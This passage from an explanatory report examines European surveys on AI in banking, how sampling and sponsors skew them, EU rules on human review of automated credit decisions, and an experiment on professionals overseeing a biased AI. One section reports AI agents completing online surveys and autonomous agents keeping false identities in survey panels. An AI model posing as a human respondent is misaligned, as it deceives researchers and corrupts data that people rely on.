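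Leaving some groups out of a survey may have a moderate effect on a single figure. In Bitkom's telephone survey, 49% ruled out AI in finance. Another question found that 7% ruled out online banking altogether, mainly older people and people who don't use the internet. If an online panel missed all of that 7%, and 90% of them also ruled out AI in finance, the panel would find (49 − 0.07 × 90) / 0.93, or 46%, instead of 49%. An age limit can matter slightly more. The debt collector EOS questioned nobody over 65. If Bitkom had left out people aged 65 and over, who make up about a quarter of German adults, its figure would have fallen from 49% to about 45%.

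Both omissions make the public look more open to AI than it is. If Postbank used an online panel, its respondents should have been less opposed to AI than Bitkom's telephone sample, not more, so the absence of offline people can't explain the 70%.

People also join panels by choice, and those who join may differ from other internet users in ways that weighting by age, sex and region doesn't correct. The Dutch markets authority, AFM (2025), warns that differences between its recent figures and those from before 2022 may be partly due to switching between a probability panel and a non-probability panel. Its survey asked which financial products people own, and the answers should depend less on the type of panel than opinions about AI do.

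"Representative" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. gfs.bern defines a representative survey as one in which every member of the population has exactly the same chance of taking part. Its own survey for the Swiss banks doesn't quite meet this standard, because panel members could take part through the panel or by telephone, and everyone else only by telephone. gfs.bern weights the results to adjust for this.

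Central banks have used more thorough methods for other questions about money. For the Bundesbank's *Payment behaviour in Germany in 2025*, the polling institute forsa surveyed 6,070 randomly selected adults by telephone and online, and asked them to keep a three-day payment diary. L&R Sozialforschung's *Studie zur Betroffenheit von digitaler finanzieller Exklusion* (2026), a study of people excluded by digital banking, combined online, telephone and in-person interviews after first testing whether people understood the questions. A working group of the Austrian central bank's forum on the digital euro accompanied the study. Adding a question on AI to a survey like the Bundesbank's would cost little and give a margin of error of at most 1.3 points under the simple formula.

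Sampling seems to explain only a few percentage points of the gap between the German and Dutch figures. Most of the difference between 22% and 70% probably comes from whose use of AI people were asked to judge, whether they could give a neutral answer, and how firmly they had to refuse. The Dutch may also be more relaxed about AI than the Germans, but these three figures can't show whether they are.

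### Answers that no person wrote

Researchers who survey people online can't see who is answering. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that warnings about AI in surveys don't distinguish between people who use AI to help them answer, AI agents that complete a survey after someone gives them the link, and autonomous agents that maintain a false identity within a panel.

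*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on a large crowdsourcing platform said they had used AI to help answer open-ended questions. The AI-written answers were more alike than the human ones. Most figures on AI and finance come from tick-box questions, where AI would save respondents little effort. AI use is more likely to affect the written comments in which respondents explain why they want a person involved.

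There is less evidence of AI agents completing whole surveys. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that chatbots could do so. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a later study in which fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies were probably not from a person. The share was about 16% among 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The flagged answers were poor, whereas answers known to come from chatbots scored better than human ones on nearly all quality measures, so the flagged answers probably came from older scripted bots.

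The study's detection tool had correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. Even with no errors on those 124 people, its false alarm rate could be about 2.4%, so it can't distinguish a survey with 1% AI responses from one with none. It might also miss unfamiliar AI agents. Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, built the tool and paid for the study. The participants had good records from earlier surveys. Westwood objects that outsiders can't test the tool, while Rothschild and colleagues, one of whom works for Prolific, object that Westwood hasn't released his code.

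The effect of software-generated answers varies by panel. If software produces 1% of the answers and all of those praise AI, the measured approval rate rises by at most one percentage point. If it produces 16%, a true approval rate of 30% would appear as 41%. Telephone polls like Bitkom's and doorstep surveys like Eurobarometer are much less exposed to this problem.

Some researchers have deliberately replaced respondents with AI. *Generative AI for surveys on payment apps* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, describes an attempt to reproduce a Dutch survey. The researchers gave ChatGPT descriptions of different people and asked it to answer as each of them. Some patterns matched the original survey. The simulated app users saw more benefits and fewer risks than the non-users, and those described as worried about privacy were less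 favourable.

ChatGPT's simulated survey answers varied less than those of real Dutch people and overstated privacy worries. Changing the instructions to ChatGPT also changed the results considerably. The researchers conclude that simulation can complement surveys but not replace them. It could help a pollster find a confusing question before paying for interviews.

A small margin of error does not rule out these faults. A researcher could simulate a million customers and report a margin of a tenth of a point, but the results would still exaggerate privacy worries. The lack of variety is a particular problem for estimating demand for human supervision, because it could hide the minority who would happily let software decide, or those who would never accept it.

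### What sponsors gain

A bank with an AI assistant and a debt collector with a call centre both gain if customers are happy to talk to software. Technology sellers can use almost any result, because they can cite confidence as evidence of a market and anxiety as a reason to buy better products. GFT, a technology firm that banks might hire, began its announcement with British consumers' nervousness about their bank's AI, although most were happy for banks to use it in a supporting role.

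The two German headlines also suit their sponsors' interests. Postbank offers personal advice, and David Dommel, who runs its digital performance marketing, commented that many people still want a contact who takes responsibility. Bitkom represents companies that sell AI. Sponsors can get a favourable headline without inventing anything, because they can choose both the questions and the headline. Regulators have no product to sell, but a finding that people want protection supports their work.

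The online bank bunq's survey of 7,000 people can be used to support very different accounts of public attitudes. *Confessing to the Algorithm* (2026), bunq's release for the American market, says that Americans who actively consult AI about money are "up to six times more likely" to say that they save. People who are already trying to save may be more likely to ask AI about it, and "up to" means that the figure is the largest of several. But the same release also reports that most Americans trust human advice more. CFOtech UK reported that British consumers were among the least likely in the survey to trust AI to manage money.

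Newspapers can blur a result further by combining different attitudes. The Irish Times' *Trust in AI’s financial acumen reaches almost 40%, neobank survey suggests* (2026) begins with the share of Irish people who find AI more trustworthy than humans "or at least" think people are more upfront with it. Someone may be frank with a chatbot because it can't be shocked, but still not trust its advice.

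Striking results are also easier to find when a survey reports many figures. A survey with 20 questions in seven countries produces 140 national figures, and about seven of them will miss the true value by more than their margin of error through chance alone. Those seven may include the figures that look most newsworthy.

A full report makes selective presentation easier to spot. Bitkom's press release puts the finding that 24% trust AI more than human advice under the subheading "high trust in AI advice", while the full report's summary has "only" 24%. The release does give the 49% who rule out AI in its opening paragraph, so a careful journalist would not be misled. It also dates an earlier online banking figure of 81% to 2023, but the report's chart shows 76% for that year and 81% for 2024.

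### Checking a new survey

- Find the question in its original language. If only a paraphrase is available, don't build an argument on a difference of a few points.
- Check whether people judged the bank's use of AI or their own, and whether the question named a task.
- Look for a neutral option and the share of "don't know" answers. If people agreed with a single statement, imagine how they might have answered the opposite one.
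- Ask who had no chance of taking part, such as people over 65 or those who are offline.
- Estimate the margin for the group in question. Near 50%, it is roughly 100 divided by the square root of the number of people, so about 3 points for 1,000 people and 10 points for 100.
- Before accepting a trend, make sure that the wording, the answer options and the type of sample stayed the same.
- Work out which result the sponsor would least like to publish, then look for it in the full tables.

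## Do existing rules and human reviewers give people what they ask for?

In KPMG's Dutch survey, 83% of respondents agreed that AI must never independently take decisions that directly affect their lives. EU law is less strict. A bank may let software refuse a loan on its own if it meets certain conditions, and the customer can then ask a person to reconsider. EU countries have had to apply the strongest version of this right, which covers consumer loans, only since 20 November 2026.

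### A ban with exceptions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) described the article as a prohibition in principle, which companies must obey even if no customer invokes it.

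A company may still automate the decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

The self-employed carpenter's bank refused her €15,000 after a broken wrist reduced her income for one quarter. The bank has two lawful ways to decide on such an application. A loan officer can judge it with the model's help, in which case Article 22 doesn't apply, or the bank can let the software decide under one of the article's exceptions and offer a review to anyone who asks. The bank makes this choice, so the GDPR gives the carpenter no right to a human in the loop.

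### When a score is already a decision

The CJEU case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but it wouldn't disclose which factors it had used or how much each counted, citing trade secrecy. It also said that it only supplied information to its business partners, who made the decisions.

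SCHUFA knew how it had calculated OQ's score but said it decided nothing, while the lender made the decision but would generally not know the details of the calculation. If the judges had accepted SCHUFA's argument, OQ would have had nobody to question. The CJEU closed this gap on 7 December 2023 by ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

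The ruling makes it harder for lenders to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve automated decisions. If the carpenter's bank buys scores from an agency and a loan officer refuses every applicant with a low score, the scores still fall under Article 22. But the CJEU didn't define how strongly a lender must rely on a score, so a bank that seriously weighs it against income and savings may fall outside the ruling. The judges also left the German court to examine whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

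### New rights for borrowers

The new consumer credit law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), gives borrowers a right to human intervention whenever their assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. This avoids the dispute over what counts as fully automated. The carpenter could therefore request a review even if a loan officer had already looked at the model's result.

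The applicant can demand a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. If the bank refuses her, it must tell her so without delay, disclose that it used automated processing, and explain her right to a human assessment and how to contest the refusal. The article sets no deadline for the review and doesn't require the reviewer to be new to the case.

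Lenders must not base the assessment on special categories of personal data, which include health data, and this rule has no exception for information the borrower supplies. Read strictly, it stops the reviewer from considering the medical papers about her broken wrist. She might do better to send invoices showing that her income has recovered.

The directive protects consumers, so the carpenter has these rights if she borrows for a new kitchen at home. If the loan is for a bandsaw for her workshop, she is borrowing as a business and probably has to rely on the GDPR.

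Her country matters too, because a directive applies to private banks through national laws. Governments had to adopt these laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them a year later, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023). Austria has adopted a new consumer credit act, according to Handelsverband's *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026). This Austrian retail association welcomes the protection against excessive debt but warns of high bureaucratic costs, since the rules now also cover "buy now, pay later" offers. Spain was late, and in October 2026 the European Commission gave it two months to adapt its law, according to Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar el crédito al consumo* (2026).

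### A person instead of the chatbot

Another 2023 law covers financial services sold at a distance, such as online. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive amending Directive 2011/83/EU as regards financial services contracts* (2023) describes a customer's right to request human intervention when using a fully automated interface, such as a chatbot or robo-adviser. Ireland's version lets customers ask for a person instead of an AI chatbot when they buy financial products, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *New Rights for Financial Services Consumers Introduced* (2026).

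This right to human contact is meant to help customers understand how the contract would affect their finances, according to a European Parliament summary. *Distance Marketing Reforms*, a guide by the law firm Arthur Cox, says the right applies before the contract is made and, in justified cases, afterwards. A customer can use it to find out what a loan costs, but not to overturn a refusal.

Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* describes EU law as guaranteeing human intervention when consumers deal with chatbots in financial services. But the directive's preamble limits this guarantee by giving precedence to other EU laws that already regulate how firms explain particular products, such as those on mortgages, investments and insurance. The right may therefore not cover much of the robo-advice that the preamble mentions. Consumer credit also has its own rules on explanations, so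 the carpenter probably gains little from the directive.

### The AI Act's duties come later

The AI Act classes credit scoring as a high-risk use of AI, along with risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The high-risk category doesn't include car or home insurance, and its entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. A bank that uses such a system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't require a person to approve each loan decision, although for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, it generally requires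 two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The new date for credit assessment and other stand-alone high-risk uses is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the delay, but that the duty to disclose chatbots to customers still took effect in August.

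The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them. This right is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it applies only if the system is high-risk. If a customer invokes it before December 2027, her bank may dispute whether it applies yet.

### One refused loan under four laws

If the carpenter is borrowing as a consumer, the laws give her the following.

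| Law | What she can demand | Form of human involvement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention, a hearing and a way to contest the refusal, if software alone decided | Review on request | Applies |
| Consumer credit directive | An explanation, a hearing and a review, if automated processing played any part | Review on request | Applies where national law has adopted it |
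| Distance-selling directive | A person to explain the contract before she signs and, in justified cases, afterwards | Human contact | Applies, but gives way to laws on specific products |
| AI Act | An explanation of the AI's role, but no review | Oversight of the system, at least through monitoring | Oversight duties start on 2 December 2027 |

None of these laws gives her the right to a human in the loop, which is the arrangement closest to what the Dutch majority endorsed. The American job seekers also valued it far more than a review on request.

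Customers whose bank blocks a legitimate payment have less protection, even though most of those in DECTA's survey first tried to reach a person. The credit directive doesn't apply to payments, the distance-selling right covers having a contract explained, not having a payment released, and the AI Act doesn't treat fraud detection as credit scoring. The GDPR helps only if the block affects the customer significantly. A frozen account in the week the rent is due might meet that test, but a declined card at a café probably wouldn't.

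A right to a review also does little for people who don't know that software judged them. Most people in the UK in 2024 had never heard of AI being used in credit scoring, and few Dutch people knew how their bank used AI. Those surveys didn't ask about Article 22, but people who have never heard of automated credit scoring are unlikely to know how to contest its decisions.

The notice that must now come with a refusal could make a real difference because it reaches people when they need it. In the earlier example of 40 wrongful refusals, one in ten customers asked for a review and two got their loans. If a clear notice raised the share who ask to one in four, five would get their loans, which is still far fewer than the 20 whom an officer in the loop would help.

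### What banks do and what their executives expect

Current practice is more cautious than the law requires. In 2024, Dutch financial institutions told their supervisors that they thought it important to keep a human in the loop, and British firms described only 2% of their AI uses as fully autonomous.

Many executives expect this to change. In a 2026 survey of 300 bank executives worldwide, 76% expected AI to make autonomous credit or risk decisions at scale within five years. Few of them may work in Europe, and "risk" decisions could include actions other than refusing loans, such as lowering a company's credit limit. Executives may also overestimate how quickly their own banks will change. Still, the forecast could come true in the EU without a change in the law, as long as banks use one of the exceptions in Article 22 and review the cases of customers who ask.

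Europeans could therefore have less human involvement in lending than they do now, even as their formal rights grow. How much they would lose depends partly on how well loan officers correct a model's mistakes.

### Bankers and recruiters against a biased machine

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether people who have the final say prevent an AI from discriminating. The participants were 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany.

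The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each did sums for five minutes, a task that later served as the "job". Each also received a loan of 100 units (worth €4.30), which grew to 300 units, and decided how much to pay back. On average, they returned 108 units.

Gaudeul and colleagues trained two kinds of model on these results. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI ignored both.

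In summer 2023, the professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with recruiters deciding whom to hire and bankers whom to lend to. Their pay depended partly on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. A third had no AI, a third saw grades from the fair AI and a third saw grades from the generic one. The researchers told those with AI which kind they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

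The AI had little influence on the professionals' choices. Even when it graded one applicant much better than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one.

Their independence didn't improve the lending. The table shows the average repayment on a loan of 100 units.

| Bankers' group | From applicants the bankers chose | From applicants the AI recommended |
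|---|---|---|
| No AI | 109.1 | – |
| Fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 |

Bankers did no better than they would have by picking applicants at random. Those with the generic AI would have doubled their profit, from about 10 units to 20, by always following it. This comparison probably overstates the AI's advantage, because the researchers built the models from the same 528 applicants and didn't test them on new people. The bankers were also predicting how strangers would behave in a game, which loan officers don't learn to do.

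Human control didn't stop the discrimination either. Without AI, the professionals as a whole favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women, but German professionals still favoured Germans over Italians. With the generic AI, Italian applicants succeeded less often. The project's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that the generic AI also turned the preference for women into a bias against them. In the longer report, this reversal appears mainly among male professionals.

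Professionals overseeing the generic AI could reject most of its recommendations and still pass on some of its bias, because the recommendations pushed in the same direction every time. For example, if men and women would each win half of the contests without advice, and advice in favour of men changes five choices in every hundred, men win 55 to 45.

The professionals who said they had relied on the AI didn't follow it more often than the others. The professionals also rated the generic AI no less fair than the fair one, despite the researchers' warning. A bank therefore can't find out whether its reviewers correct the model just by asking them.

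The summary in EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this for people who choose between brief profiles, but applies less well to loan reviews. The discrimination results combine bankers with recruiters, and without AI the bankers didn't discriminate by gender, nationality or age. More importantly, customers usually ask for a review because they have information that the model didn't use, but the professionals in the experiment saw only the same six facts about each applicant as the generic AI. They couldn't call anyone, read a letter or find out that an applicant had broken a wrist, so they could add only their own judgement and prejudices.

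### Too much deference, or deference in the wrong cases

Many Britons worry that bank staff would rely too heavily on credit-scoring technology. Researchers call such overreliance automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without questioning it. The Joint Research Centre's professionals had the opposite problem of relying too little on a machine's output, which is classed in the conference paper as algorithm aversion.

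Other studies suggest that reviewers defer to AI selectively. Gaudeul and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found that people tend to rely on AI when it supports what they already believe. A 2023 article they cite, by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, found that officials who deal directly with the public trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgement.

Selective deference is a serious weakness in a safeguard, because reviewers are least likely to question the model when its output matches their own prejudices. A loan officer who thinks the self-employed are unreliable will probably find the model's refusal of the carpenter's application convincing, but might look much harder at an approval. Such matches may be common if the model was trained on a bank's past lending to similar customers.

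But the evidence is still thin. Kaya and Bogers (2026), who study recruitment, write that actual comparisons of the fairness of human, AI and combined decisions "remain scarce". Results from hiring, public offices and games may also not apply to loan officers, who must follow rules and may have to justify their decisions.

Reviewers can also do harm by overturning correct refusals. Suppose a model refuses 200 applicants, 40 of them wrongly. A reviewer who corrects half of the mistakes gives 20 people a loan they can repay. If she also overturns one in ten of the 160 correct refusals, another 16 people get a loan they probably can't repay. Approving a loan out of sympathy doesn't help a borrower who defaults a year later, and the new directive lets lenders grant credit only if repayment is likely.

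### A hearing and someone to answer for the decision

Even a reviewer who seldom changes the outcome may be worth having. *Better together*, an article on human oversight in the AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as part of fairness, along with the absence of discrimination. On this view, the carpenter has a legitimate interest in having someone listen to her, give her reasons and take responsibility for the decision. The article argues about what oversight is for and doesn't test whether reviewers provide these things.

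There is good evidence that people want explanations and a way to contest decisions. The lending experiment by Yurrita and colleagues suggests that people value both, and the hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that people value appeals for more than the errors they correct. The consumer credit directive matches these preferences quite well, since it combines an explanation, a hearing and a review.

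It is much less clear that customers get a real hearing in practice. Thirteen of the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment gave interviews afterwards. They thought they were better than AI at judging individual cases, but they also saw themselves as representing their employer and showed little willingness to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they rarely learned whether their decisions had turned out well.

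A reassuring conversation can also hide a poor review. A banker's involvement made customers of the German savings bank more willing to follow AI advice. A friendly employee's explanation might similarly lead a refused borrower to accept a wrong decision instead of challenging it.

Banks could find out how much their reviewers contribute by recording each review, including any new information the customer supplied and whether the decision changed. The bank will eventually see who repays the loans that reviewers grant after the model refuses them. If these borrowers repay about as often as those the model approved, the reviewers are finding people it wrongly turned away. If many more of them default, the reviewers are probably being kind rather than accurate. The record can't reveal mistakes among people the bank refused twice, because they never receive a loan to repay.
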